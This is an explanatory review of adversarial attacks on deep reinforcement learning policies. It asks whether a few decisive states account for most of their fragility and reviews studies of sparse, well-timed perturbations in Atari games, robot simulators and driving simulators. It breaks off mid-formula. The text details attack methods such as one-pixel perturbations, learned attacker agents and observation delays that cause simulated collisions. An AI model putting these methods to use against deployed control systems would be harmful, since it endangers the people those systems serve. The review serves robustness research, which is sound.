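# Why a few decisive states account for much of the fragility of deep reinforcement learning policies

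## What does it mean for a policy to be fragile at only a few states?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. These networks have learned to play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots, often very well. They can also fail badly when someone slightly alters their input, and experiments since 2017 suggest that altering it at a few well-chosen moments can be enough to cause such failures.

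### The terms, in a game of Pong

Pong is table tennis reduced to two paddles and a ball. In the research version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent moves the right paddle and the computer plays the left. At each step the agent receives an observation, here an image of the screen, and chooses one of six actions, each of which moves the paddle up, moves it down or leaves it where it is. The agent earns a reward of +1 for getting the ball past the opponent and −1 for letting it through. An episode is one game, which runs until a side has 21 points. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so it lies between −21 and +21. The policy is the learned rule that the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

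A step is one decision by the policy. Each step lasts four screen frames because the game software repeats the chosen action, but papers on Atari games (old console games such as Pong) often use "step" and "frame" interchangeably.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. For example, a single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so researchers usually feed the network the last four images together. The distinction matters here because someone can tamper with the observation without changing the state.

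Suppose the agent moves its paddle down when it should have moved up. This loses the point if the ball is about to arrive, but does no harm if the ball is on the far side of the court, because the agent has time to bring the paddle back. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates both cases with one game. At step 84, with the ball close, a small change to the image made the agent go down instead of up, and it missed. At step 25, with the ball far away, a small change had no effect on the reward.

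In Breakout, a game in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play, the critical states end before the ball arrives. The method in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) marked frames in which the paddle still had to reach the ball, but not a frame in which the paddle was already sure to hit it.

### What one wrong action costs

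Two quantities make this exact. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on. The error cost of action a is the difference:

error cost of a in s = V(s) − Q(s, a)

Textbooks more often use the same difference with its sign reversed, under the name of advantage.

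Suppose a policy wins every rally and needs five more points to finish the game, so V(s) is 5. While the ball is far away, a wrong move also has a Q of 5, so its error cost is 0. When the ball is at the paddle, a wrong move gives the opponent a point and the policy then wins its five, so Q is 4 and the error cost is 1.

Because the agent follows the policy after the wrong action, the error cost already accounts for recovery, the policy's ability to return to a good course. The early mistake in Pong has no error cost only because the policy brings the paddle back. A policy that had never learned to do so would lose the point from the same position. The error cost therefore depends on both the state and the policy. It can even be negative, if the imposed action happens to be better than the one the policy would have chosen.

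Estimates of V and Q can also make a slow-acting mistake look less serious than it is. Many algorithms compute them with a discount factor, a number just below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At 0.99, the setting Karino and colleagues used for Breakout, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later counts for only 37 percent of its size.

Researchers knew that a wrong action does much more harm in some states than in others before anyone used this fact in an attack. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network that estimates the value of the state separately from the differences between actions, because in many states the choice of action changes nothing. In the paper's example, the driving game Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near.

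A state is decisive when some available action would lose a large part of the remaining return. By that standard, a state in Pong where the agent can miss the ball is only modestly decisive, because a policy that loses one point and wins every other rally still wins the game 21 to 1. One mistake matters much more in a maze that Karino and colleagues built. The maze has 121 cells, and a cliff fills the centre column except for one gap, which the agent must pass through to reach the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, falling off the cliff gives −1, and either one ends the episode. In the gap, a single step up or down changes the return from +1 to −1.

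How many decisive states this maze has depends on the measure. Karino and colleagues rank states by the variance of Q across all actions, each counted equally, and the gap comes out on top. But there are also 20 cells beside the cliff from which one of the four moves is fatal. For a policy that otherwise reaches the goal, and without discounting, the variance is 1 in the gap and 0.75 in those cells, while the worst error cost is 2 in all of them. The variance suits a question about random slips. Someone who can choose the mistake cares about the worst action, and for that purpose the maze has 21 decisive cells. (Karino and colleagues also label the top tenth of states "critical" by assumption, so their labels are no evidence that a tenth of states is decisive.)

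### False observations and forced actions

An experimenter can cause a wrong action by overriding the policy and imposing the action directly (a forced action). For example, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) measures how much reward an agent loses on average after a run of random actions. Forced actions test only how much reward a wrong action loses, because the network doesn't choose them.

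A perturbation to an agent's observation does harm only by changing the action its network chooses. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard formal account, in which the policy chooses its action from a false observation and the environment then moves on from the true state. For example, a car may hit a wall because it planned its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading. The false observation must come from a permitted set, usually close neighbours of the true one. This definition is still in use. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an attacker who changes neither the rewards nor the workings of the environment, so any loss has to come from a poor choice by the agent.

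If an attacker perturbs only one step, the expected loss equals the error cost of the action that the policy takes on the false observation. The loss therefore can't exceed the loss from forcing the worst action in the same state. It may be much smaller, because there may be no permitted perturbation that makes the network choose that action.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that networks are fragile because they add up thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can combine into a large change in the output. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks are also fragile because they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so a disturbance aimed at one concept affects others.

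Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to try this on trained policies, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained policies on four Atari games, including Pong, with three learning algorithms, and perturbed the input at every step. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the average score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, too small for a person to see or an ordinary screen to display. The change existed only in the numbers that entered the network, so an attacker who had to work through a real image would need a bigger one.

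Huang and colleagues also show single steps from Pong in which the policy picks a good action on the original image but loses the point on the altered one. In one of them, the attack could change a few pixels by a large amount, and the most effective change added a fake ball below the real one. But their scores come from games perturbed at every step, so the scores do not separate the damage done at steps like these from the damage done at the rest.

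### Error cost and susceptibility

For a small perturbation to do harm in a given state, some wrong action must be expensive there, and the perturbation must be able to bring that action about. The second condition concerns susceptibility, meaning how easily a small perturbation makes the policy choose a wrong action in that state. Error cost and susceptibility can combine in four ways:

- Both are high. The ball in Pong is close, and an invisible change to the image sends the paddle the wrong way, as in the examples from Huang and colleagues.
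- The error cost is high and the susceptibility low. A car is on an empty, straight road. The road looks like a place where little depends on the driver, but *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a sudden turn of the wheel can end in a wall. If the network favours "straight on" by a wide margin, no small perturbation will produce that turn.
- The error cost is low and the susceptibility high. The ball in Pong is far away and the policy has no clear preference among its moves, so a slight nudge changes the move, without consequence.
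- Both are low. The paddle in Breakout is already under the ball, and the policy strongly favours holding still. A small perturbation does not change the action, and a different action would still hit the ball.

Measuring susceptibility alone misses most of this, as a theorem by Zhang and colleagues illustrates. They prove that the return a policy loses under the worst permitted perturbations is at most a constant times the largest shift those perturbations can cause in its action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between -1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800. The discounted return always lies between -100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and the bound is uninformative unless the largest shift is below about one percentage point. More importantly, the constant is the same for every state, so a policy that is easy to mislead only on an open road gets the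 same guarantee as one that is equally easy to mislead only in front of a wall.

Low susceptibility alone doesn't make a policy good, because if a policy ignores its observations, changing them cannot affect its actions. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, a policy that acts at random still collects some reward under an attack that leaves the policy that is optimal without the attack with none.

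There are reasons to expect decisive states, where a wrong action loses the most reward, to be either more or less susceptible to perturbation than other states. A deep Q-network (DQN), one of the three kinds of policy that Huang and colleagues attacked, estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In decisive states the actions differ greatly in value, so the estimates should be far apart and a perturbation has to change them more to reverse their order. This makes those states less susceptible. But Wang and colleagues found that the part of their Enduro network that compares actions responds to the image when a car is immediately in front, and responds little to it on an open road. A network that responds more strongly to the image probably also responds more strongly to tampering with it, which would make decisive states more susceptible.

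### The concentration claim

A policy is fragile at only a few states if a small share of the steps in an episode accounts for most of the return that wrong actions could lose. To measure this, we can let the policy play an episode undisturbed and add up how much return the worst available action would lose at each step. In a game of 1,000 steps, for example, the worst action might lose 0.9 at each of 40 steps and 0.01 at each of the other 960. The losses would then total 45.6, and 36 of that, or 79 percent, would come from 4 percent of the steps. This total does not predict the loss from perturbing every step, since each wrong action changes which states come next. When only perturbations are considered, the definition is narrower, because it counts only the wrong actions that a permitted perturbation can cause.

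An attack's budget is the number of steps in an episode that the attacker may perturb. A small budget can be enough even if fragility is not concentrated in a few states, just as one push is enough to topple someone on a tightrope at any step. Lin and colleagues reported that they could do as much damage as an attack on every step while perturbing a quarter as often, which fits the concentration claim but does not establish it. To show concentration, an experiment also has to show that the same number of perturbations at other moments does much less harm.

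The first question is how strong the evidence is under that comparison. If the pattern holds up, its cause could lie in the task, since some games and roads have points where a small mistake leads to failure, or in what the policy failed to learn. The pattern would also matter to anyone who relies on an average robustness score or has to decide when to monitor a working agent.

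## How few perturbed steps were enough in the first experiments?

Between 2017 and 2020, the number of steps researchers had to perturb to ruin an episode fell from all of them to a handful, and in one simulated drive to a single step out of about 400. Much of that drop came from better ways of choosing when to perturb, so each number makes sense only alongside the rule used to choose the steps.

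The experiments are now old, and they used small networks. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the layers of the standard Atari network, which have about 1.7 million adjustable weights in total, a tiny fraction of the number in today's large models. All the experiments ran in games or simulators, not working systems, and the attacker could directly alter the network's inputs.

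### Better moments for the same number of steps

Huang and colleagues perturbed every step of their games. At about the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tried perturbing fewer steps. They tested one game, Pong, and one algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy alongside an estimate of the state value V. They changed each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the size that had often halved the scores of Huang and colleagues' policies.

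When Kos and Song perturbed only every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode, they did little damage. They then perturbed only frames whose value estimate was above a threshold, reasoning that an attacker should strike when the agent is close to a reward. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode and was very effective.

This kind of comparison is needed to test the concentration claim, but the two conditions differed in both which frames were perturbed and how closely those frames were spaced. When every tenth frame is perturbed, the paddle has nine clean frames to get back into place. The value estimate probably stays high for several frames at a time, so the frames above the threshold would come in runs, and several wrong moves in a row take the paddle much further off course. Part of the difference may therefore come from bunching the perturbations. A better control would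 have placed runs of the same length at random points in the game.

A high value estimate is also only a rough guide to how much an error matters. Once the agent has hit a ball that the opponent can't reach, V is high, but no movement of the paddle can change who wins the point. Some of the 120 perturbed frames were probably wasted on such moments, and a better rule would have needed fewer.

Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation only at every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. A perturbation can therefore work on frames it wasn't computed for, so a single calculation can mislead the policy for several steps in a row.

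The pattern of the change mattered more than its size. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely hurt the policy, although it was up to twenty times as large as the crafted changes. At 0.05, random noise did severe damage too. When Kos and Song trained the policy further on disturbed images, it withstood crafted changes better, even changes larger than those it had trained on. But when they mapped which action the policy chose for many slightly altered versions of one image, the map was at least as fragmented as before this training, so small changes could still switch the action.

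Lin and colleagues widened the test to five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command) and two algorithms, A3C and DQN. Their rule perturbs a step when the policy strongly favours its most preferred action over its least preferred one, assuming that a well-trained policy has strong preferences only where the choice matters. Their perturbations also aimed to make the policy take its least preferred action, while Kos and Song's only pushed it away from its preferred one. With this rule, perturbing an average of 25 percent of the steps across the games did as much damage as perturbing every step.

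Perturbing the other 75 percent of steps therefore didn't lower the return any further. This doesn't show that perturbing those steps was harmless, because the return has a minimum. In Pong the minimum is −21, so an attack that reaches it by perturbing a quarter of the steps will look as strong as one that perturbs more.

In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) later compared the preference rule with random timing in three simulators: a robot arm that earns reward while its hand is in a target area, a vehicle that collects yellow bananas and avoids blue ones, and a toy car on a track. The arm's DQN policy scored 30.2 undisturbed, 22.8 when the disturbances came at random times, and 5.2 when they followed the preference rule. The three scores were 12.1, 10.8 and 6.9 for the banana collector, and 1.2, 0.8 and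 0.4 for the toy car. Policies trained with A3C followed the same pattern.

These results support the claim that timing matters and extend it beyond Atari. However, Yang and colleagues capped the random attack at 40 steps per episode and don't report how many steps the preference rule disturbed, which may have been more. The disturbances were also crude. The scores average over three kinds, one of which blanks out the entire observation.

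Lin and colleagues also tested a more ambitious attack, which perturbed a series of consecutive steps to lead the agent to a state the attacker had chosen. In three of their five games, it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the target was less than about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the attacker's model of the game predicted the next images less accurately.

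### One pixel in six frames

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested an attacker that could only feed the network inputs and read its outputs. It could change only a few pixels of an image, and only in selected frames. The policies came pretrained from a public collection and covered six Atari games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider) and four algorithms. These were DQN and three others (PPO2, A2C and ACKTR) that train policies to output a probability for each action. The attacker perturbs a frame when these probabilities have low entropy, meaning that they are concentrated on one action. Like the preference gap, entropy measures how confident the policy is.

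The most striking result came from Breakout, where the DQN policy's average score fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames per game. One pixel is about 0.014 percent of the 84 by 84 image. Six frames are about 1 percent of the 535 in an average game, though a successful attack affects this percentage by shortening the game.

Six frames can be enough in Breakout partly because the player has only five lives and loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle. With six perturbed frames for five lives, nearly every one must have led to a missed ball, unless the policy lost some lives through its own mistakes. The rule therefore selected almost only decisive states for this policy.

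The PPO2 policy for the same game also lost much of its score, but this took 27 perturbed frames. The game and the rule were the same, so the number of frames needed depends on the policy as well as the task. PPO2 might have learned to recover better, or its confident moments might less often have been the decisive ones.

In the other games, Qu and colleagues let the attacker change up to ten pixels per frame and perturb every frame in which the policy was more confident than average. Changing four pixels or fewer reduced the score to almost nothing in most games. One pixel was enough for all four Breakout policies and for the DQN policies for Qbert and BeamRider. Overall, DQN policies were the easiest to mislead and ACKTR policies the hardest.

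Huang et al. and Lin et al. had also found DQN more vulnerable than the other algorithms they tested in most of their games. Lin et al. suggested this was because A3C generally plays Atari better, and a stronger policy may be more robust. In Space Invaders, however, the A2C policy started with a higher score than the DQN policy and lost it faster under attack.

With four pixels per frame, Qu and colleagues report the following shares of perturbed frames:

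- In Pong, about 10 percent brought the DQN and PPO2 policies to around −20, close to the worst possible result. The A2C and ACKTR policies held out longer.
- In Breakout, less than 5 percent ruined the DQN policy's score.
- In BeamRider, about 20 percent left every policy with fewer than 2,000 points. The DQN and PPO2 policies had started at around 14,000.

These figures come from an early version of the paper. In the final version, the DQN policies for Pong and Seaquest seem much more robust, because they kept their scores until the threshold was close to 1, the setting at which the rule selects every frame. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the rule selecting few frames in these games at lower thresholds. The threshold is not the share of frames selected, so these results don't show that the attacker had to perturb nearly every frame.

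The way the rule treats DQN probably explains this. A DQN produces values for actions, which Qu and colleagues had to convert into probabilities. In Pong, a mistake loses about a point, so the values of the actions are close together and the conversion gives them nearly equal probabilities. The policy then appears unsure almost everywhere, even in states where it always picks the right action. If so, the early figure of 10 percent and the late collapse in the final version may reflect the same behaviour.

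Qu and colleagues also noticed that a perturbation that had worked on one frame sometimes worked on the next attacked frame without a new search. Kos and Song had found something similar when they reused perturbations, but theirs altered far more pixels.

### One or two steps

In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict what would happen after each possible wrong action, and perturbed the policy only if the predicted outcome was bad enough. This rule doesn't use the policy's confidence, but someone has to define "bad" for each task, for example by the distance between paddle and ball. Their other rule avoids this by training a second agent to choose both the moment and the wrong action. The second agent earns reward when the first one loses it.

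In Pong and Breakout, with policies trained by A3C, the look-ahead rule had to perturb two consecutive steps to make the paddle miss the ball. One step was not enough, presumably because the policy still had time to bring the paddle back. Two steps cause only one missed ball, so making the policy lose a whole game takes many more.

If the Pong policy in Kos and Song's experiment also recovered this well unless two steps in a row were perturbed, isolated perturbations at every tenth frame would hardly ever have made it lose a point, wherever they fell. In that case, bunching may explain a good part of the difference they found.

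Sun and colleagues' results are more reliable on this point, because their perturbed steps were always adjacent. They fixed the number of steps at two and varied how bad the predicted outcome had to be before the attack went ahead. With a low threshold, the attack went ahead even if the paddle would end up only slightly out of place, and it was less effective. With a very high threshold, it rarely went ahead. At thresholds in between, two steps were enough to lower the average return a great deal.

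They also ran Lin and colleagues' preference rule for comparison. To match the look-ahead rule, it needed at least six steps in Pong (9 percent of the steps) and five in Breakout (4.5 percent). Both shares are well below the 25 percent that Lin and colleagues had reported as an average over five games. The trained second agent needed three steps per lost ball in both games, one more than the look-ahead rule, which had the advantage of a definition of danger made for each game.

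Sun and colleagues tested policies trained by PPO (proximal policy optimization) on four simulated-robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with the second agent choosing which steps to perturb. Perturbing one step was enough to cut the return heavily in Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops forward. It took two steps in InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart), three in Walker2d (a two-legged robot), and five in HalfCheetah (a running robot with a front and a back leg). Each step lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five add up to about 20 milliseconds.

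HalfCheetah may have required the most perturbed steps because its episodes, in the standard version of the task, run for a fixed time whatever happens, which gives the policy a chance to recover. In the standard versions of Hopper, Walker2d and InvertedPendulum, a fall ends the episode, so the agent loses all the reward it could still have collected.

Sun and colleagues induced the chosen wrong action with a method of crafting perturbations that they report succeeds every time. Their results are therefore close to those of forcing the action directly. They show how much a well-chosen wrong action harms performance, but not whether a policy is easier to mislead in decisive states than in others.

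### Which turn of the wheel causes a crash

The most detailed of these experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy, trained with the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm, chose a steering angle between −1 and 1 at each step. Perturbing a single step was usually enough to make the car collide or go out of control.

Sun and colleagues took one drive and worked out, for each step, what would happen if the car steered at a different angle at that step alone and the policy then drove on as usual. They plotted the results for 200 steering angles per step on a map, with steps along one axis and angles along the other, and marked each point as safe or a crash. They first drew the map from their model's predictions and then tested the same actions in the simulator.

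In their worked example, no wrong steering angle at step 36 would have taken the car far from the middle of the road. At step 64, at least one wrong angle would have done so, and the car would have been in danger three steps later. Like the cells beside the cliff in Karino and colleagues' maze, such a step can be decisive even if most other steering angles are harmless.

No other experiment of the period came as close to measuring how much harm each mistaken action would do at each step, though the map covers only one drive by one policy. The model's predictions agreed with the simulator 81.5 percent of the time, which is hard to judge without knowing how much of the map is safe. If crashes filled a fifth of it, predicting "safe" everywhere would be right 80 percent of the time. This doubt doesn't apply to the crashes in the simulator, which didn't depend on the model's predictions.

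### Confident on the straight, in danger near the corner

The preference rule can't work with a continuous range of steering angles, so Sun and colleagues used A3C to train another policy with seven fixed steering positions for the comparison. The preference rule had to perturb about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do as much damage as the look-ahead rule did with one.

The two rules selected different parts of the road. The policy's preference for one action over the others was strongest between steps 65 and 95, where the car was driving straight and usually had enough room and time to recover from one step of wrong steering. The look-ahead rule mostly selected steps 105 to 135, near a corner, where the car was unstable and a wrong turn of the wheel could easily cause a collision.

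Sun and colleagues attribute the strong preference on the straight to the rewards. In TORCS the agent earns reward at every step for driving fast along the middle of the road, and it earns more on the straight. Another, more general reason may be that the probabilities a policy gives to actions need not reflect how much better the best action is. If steering straight on is better by even 0.01, enough training can raise its probability to nearly 1. Near a corner, two steering positions might work about equally well. The policy would then show no strong preference between them, even though a third position would cause a crash.

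In Pong and Breakout, by contrast, the values given by the two rules rose and fell at similar times. The agent receives no reward most of the time, and its choice of action matters mainly when the ball is approaching the paddle. Its confidence and the harm from a wrong action have fewer chances to diverge than on a road, where every step brings some reward.

A later survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), describes the preference rule as attacking decisive states, those in which the policy is most confident. The TORCS result shows that a policy's decisive states can differ from those where it is most confident. Li and colleagues make the related objection that attacking whenever a score passes a threshold ignores the attack's long-term effects. Their method reduced the return in Pong to −11.44 by perturbing 4 percent of the steps.

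The number of steps an attack used is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest number that would have been enough. In the TORCS comparison, a researcher with only the preference rule would have concluded that the attacker had to perturb a fifth of the drive. Lin and colleagues' 25 percent may be too high for the same reason, and so may the 27 frames in Qu and colleagues' attack on PPO2, which also relied on confidence. The comparison with DQN's six frames thus doesn't prove that PPO2 is more robust.

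The table lists the main results, using "steps" for frames as well.

| Study | Task and algorithm | Steps perturbed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song | Pong, A3C | about 125 per episode, at every tenth step | little damage |
| Kos and Song | Pong, A3C | about 120 per episode, at high value estimates | very effective |
| Lin and colleagues | five Atari games, A3C and DQN | 25 percent on average | same loss as perturbing every step |
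| Yang and colleagues | robot arm, DQN | at most 40, at random | score from 30.2 to 22.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | robot arm, DQN | chosen by preference, number not given | score from 30.2 to 5.2 |
| Qu and colleagues | Breakout, DQN | 6 on average, one pixel each | score from 224 to 13.7 |
| Qu and colleagues | Breakout, PPO2 | 27, one pixel each | large loss of score |
| Qu and colleagues | Pong, DQN and PPO2 | about 10 percent, four pixels each | score around −20 |
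| Qu and colleagues | BeamRider, DQN and PPO2 | about 20 percent, four pixels each | score from about 14,000 to under 2,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | Pong and Breakout, A3C | 2 per missed ball | paddle misses the ball |
| Sun and colleagues | TORCS, DDPG | 1 | usually a collision or loss of control |
| Sun and colleagues | Hopper, PPO | 1 | large loss of return |
| Sun and colleagues | InvertedPendulum, PPO | 2 | large loss of return |
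| Sun and colleagues | Walker2d, PPO | 3 | large loss of return |
| Sun and colleagues | HalfCheetah, PPO | 5 | large loss of return |

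## Does the pattern hold in newer driving and robot policies?

In newer simulated-driving experiments, an attacker who perturbs about three steps still makes most drives end in a collision. It is less clear how much of this is due to timing, because only *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) compared chosen steps with random steps under the same budget. The other studies either have no random control or perturb at fixed intervals, so they show only that a sparse attack can work. In robots, failures often seem to build up over many steps.

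### Three perturbed steps in a left turn

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, attacked driving policies in the traffic simulator SUMO. In one scenario the car turns left across traffic at a junction without lights, and in the other it merges from an on-ramp onto a main road. The policy controls only acceleration and braking. Its input is a list of numbers giving the car's speed and direction and the positions and movements of the six nearest vehicles. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

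As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is a second agent that learns when to perturb and which wrong action to aim for. Here it earns reward only when its attack leads to a collision. It could attack at up to four steps per episode. It used about three and caused collisions in 56 to 83 percent of episodes, depending on the scenario and the algorithm used to train the driving policy. Without an attack, the policies crashed in at most 2 percent of episodes.

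The 2025 paper doesn't include a constant attack for comparison, but its predecessor does. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, used the left turn and four driving policies:

| Attack on the left turn | Average steps perturbed | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 to 20 percent |
| Chosen steps, chosen wrong action | 2.0 to 3.4 | 88 to 98 percent |
| Every step, chosen wrong action | 17 to 23 | 79 to 100 percent |
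| Every step, random action | 22 to 26 | 38 to 76 percent |
| Forced action at chosen steps | 1.6 to 3.9 | 94 to 100 percent |

Perturbing three well-chosen steps did about as much damage as perturbing every step until the crash. For one policy it did more, 98 percent against 79 percent. An attacker that can perturb every step could match the sparse attack by targeting the action the policy would have chosen anyway at all the other steps, so the lower score probably means that this attacker had learned less well. The constant attack is therefore not an upper limit on the damage.

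Forcing the wrong action directly worked only slightly better than inducing it through a false observation. So at the moments the attacker chose, these policies were in decisive states and were also highly susceptible to false observations.

The attack with random actions does not randomise the timing, so it isn't the missing control. It perturbed nearly the whole episode and still caused far fewer collisions. Random acceleration and braking partly cancel out, and the car's lower average speed probably helped it avoid some crashes.

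A comparison in the 2025 paper comes closer to what is needed. Fan and colleagues first trained an attacker only to imitate earlier successful attacks. On the on-ramp, it made a policy trained by PPO crash in 16 percent of episodes, using 3.9 of its four permitted steps. The fully trained attacker, with the same budget and the same limit on the size of each perturbation, caused crashes in 83 percent using only 2.7 steps. So the number of perturbations doesn't alone determine the harm. But the attackers differed in when they struck and which wrong action they aimed for, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

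Both papers argue that the best opportunities to attack come while the car is crossing the junction, when the traffic around it changes fastest. This is plausible, but they use it as a reason for building the attack and don't support it with a record of when the attacks happened. The episodes also contain little besides the dangerous manoeuvre. Three attacked steps out of 30 is 10 percent, but three would be a far smaller share of a long drive with a few junctions.

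*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which trains a driving agent against few-step attacks, takes the 2025 results as a sign that a few critical states often dominate safety failures. The results are consistent with that reading, but also with the possibility that three wrong accelerations in a row could wreck the car almost anywhere in the junction. Only attacks at random times could distinguish the two explanations.

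### Learned timing against random timing

Xiong and Chang used CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, in a town with dense traffic. Most of their policies receive a camera image along with numbers for speed and the planned route, and control both steering and throttle. The attack replaces either the image or the numbers with those from ten steps earlier, so the policy acts on unaltered but outdated information that no longer matches the rest of its input.

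Each attack had a budget of 30 steps, in episodes of at most 50. A learned attacker chose when to delay an input and which one to delay. Two other attacks delayed inputs at random times, one delaying a randomly chosen input and the other delaying both. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Driving policy | No attack | Random times, one input | Random times, both inputs | Learned times |
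|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 18.6 |
| Driver based on a vision-language model | 2 | 0 | 2 | 62 |

The learned attacker did far more damage while using fewer steps, an average of 24 to 27 compared with 29 to 30. For the first three policies, part of its advantage may come from choosing which input to delay. That choice shouldn't matter for the driver based on a vision-language model, because the attack delayed only its images (its other input was a fixed text instruction). For that driver, the difference in timing probably raised the collision rate from at most 2 percent to 62 percent.

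This is good evidence that timing matters at an equal budget, but not that a few steps are decisive. If the random attack spread its 30 delays evenly over 50 steps, it would hit any given step 60 percent of the time, so a single decisive step that was vulnerable to a delay would have caused many collisions under random timing too. Random delays caused almost none, so the crashes more likely required a particular series of delays, perhaps a long unbroken one. Thirty random steps out of 50 mostly come in runs of two or three, with fresh observations in between, while the learned attacker could make all of its delays consecutive. As in Kos and Song's comparison in Pong, random runs of the same length would have been a better control.

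How fragile a policy looks depends on the kind of perturbation as well as its timing. Xiong and Chang also tested an attacker that learned when to act but altered the observations directly instead of delaying them. It caused collisions in 32 percent of DARRL's episodes, more than the delays did, but in only 2 percent of episodes with the driver based on a vision-language model.

### Early, late and every n-th frame

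*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop. The agents all belong to the Dreamer family and improve their policy by practising in futures that the world model generates. The full benchmark has 20 simulated tasks. Half use a robot arm, and half are DeepMind Control Suite tasks such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. The comparison of timings uses four tasks from the Control Suite.

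The benchmark's robustness score, nAUC (normalised area under the curve), combines the results for several sizes of perturbation. Let R(ε) be the average return when the attack may change each pixel by at most ε. In the timing experiments ε was 0, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The score is the area under the curve of R, divided by the area the curve would have if the agent always earned 1,000, roughly the maximum return:

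nAUC = [R(0)/2 + R(0.04) + R(0.08) + R(0.12)/2] / 3,000

A higher score means a more robust agent. The formula includes the undisturbed return R(0), so an agent that earns 960 undisturbed and nothing under any attack would still score 0.16.

Zhang and colleagues used five crafted attacks aimed at different parts of the agent, such as its choice of action or its estimate of a state's value. The table gives scores for two of the four agents, averaged over the five attacks.

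| Frames perturbed | Share of frames | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 100 percent | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 50 percent | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Every second frame | 50 percent | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Second half of the episode | 50 percent | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every fourth frame | 25 percent | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 17 percent | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The three middle timings perturb the same number of frames, so comparing them is a fair test of whether placement matters. Placement has a modest effect, and early perturbations do the most harm. But the timings don't depend on what is happening in the task, so a decisive moment could fall in either half, and the comparison would average it with hundreds of unimportant ones.

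The drop in damage from every second frame to every fourth is more telling. Random noise on every sixth frame, which should be almost harmless, left R2-Dreamer at 0.96. From that baseline, perturbing every second frame lowered performance by 0.22, and perturbing every fourth lowered it by only 0.03. If the damage came from isolated decisive frames, halving the number of perturbations should have roughly halved it, because half as many would have hit such a frame. Instead, nearly all of it disappeared. These agents seem to recover if they get three clean frames in a row, so an attack has to perturb frames more often than that to do serious damage.

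R2-Dreamer lost about 0.25 when only the first half of the episode was perturbed and about 0.18 when only the second half was. These losses sum to 0.43, close to the 0.45 it lost when every frame was perturbed. Dreamer-InfoNCE's losses add up in the same way. So the harm in these tasks seems to be spread over the episode, at least when measured by halves. Most Control Suite tasks reward the agent for holding a good position or keeping up a movement, so they offer fewer opportunities for a single mistake to ruin the episode than a crossing in traffic does.

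### How one false observation outlasts its step

Dreamer agents have a recurrent memory that holds a summary of the past. At every step, the agent estimates the current situation from this summary and the latest image, chooses an action based on the summary and the estimate, and then uses the estimate to update the summary. A false image therefore leads to a false estimate, which enters the summary and affects later actions even if every later image is correct. By contrast, a policy that sees only the last four images no longer sees a false one after three more decisions.

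With memory, the expected loss from perturbing one step is therefore no longer just the error cost of the resulting action. Let s be the true state, m the agent's memory and ã the action it takes on the false observation. After that action the true state is s′. The memory would have been m′ if the observation had been correct, but is now m̃. Then

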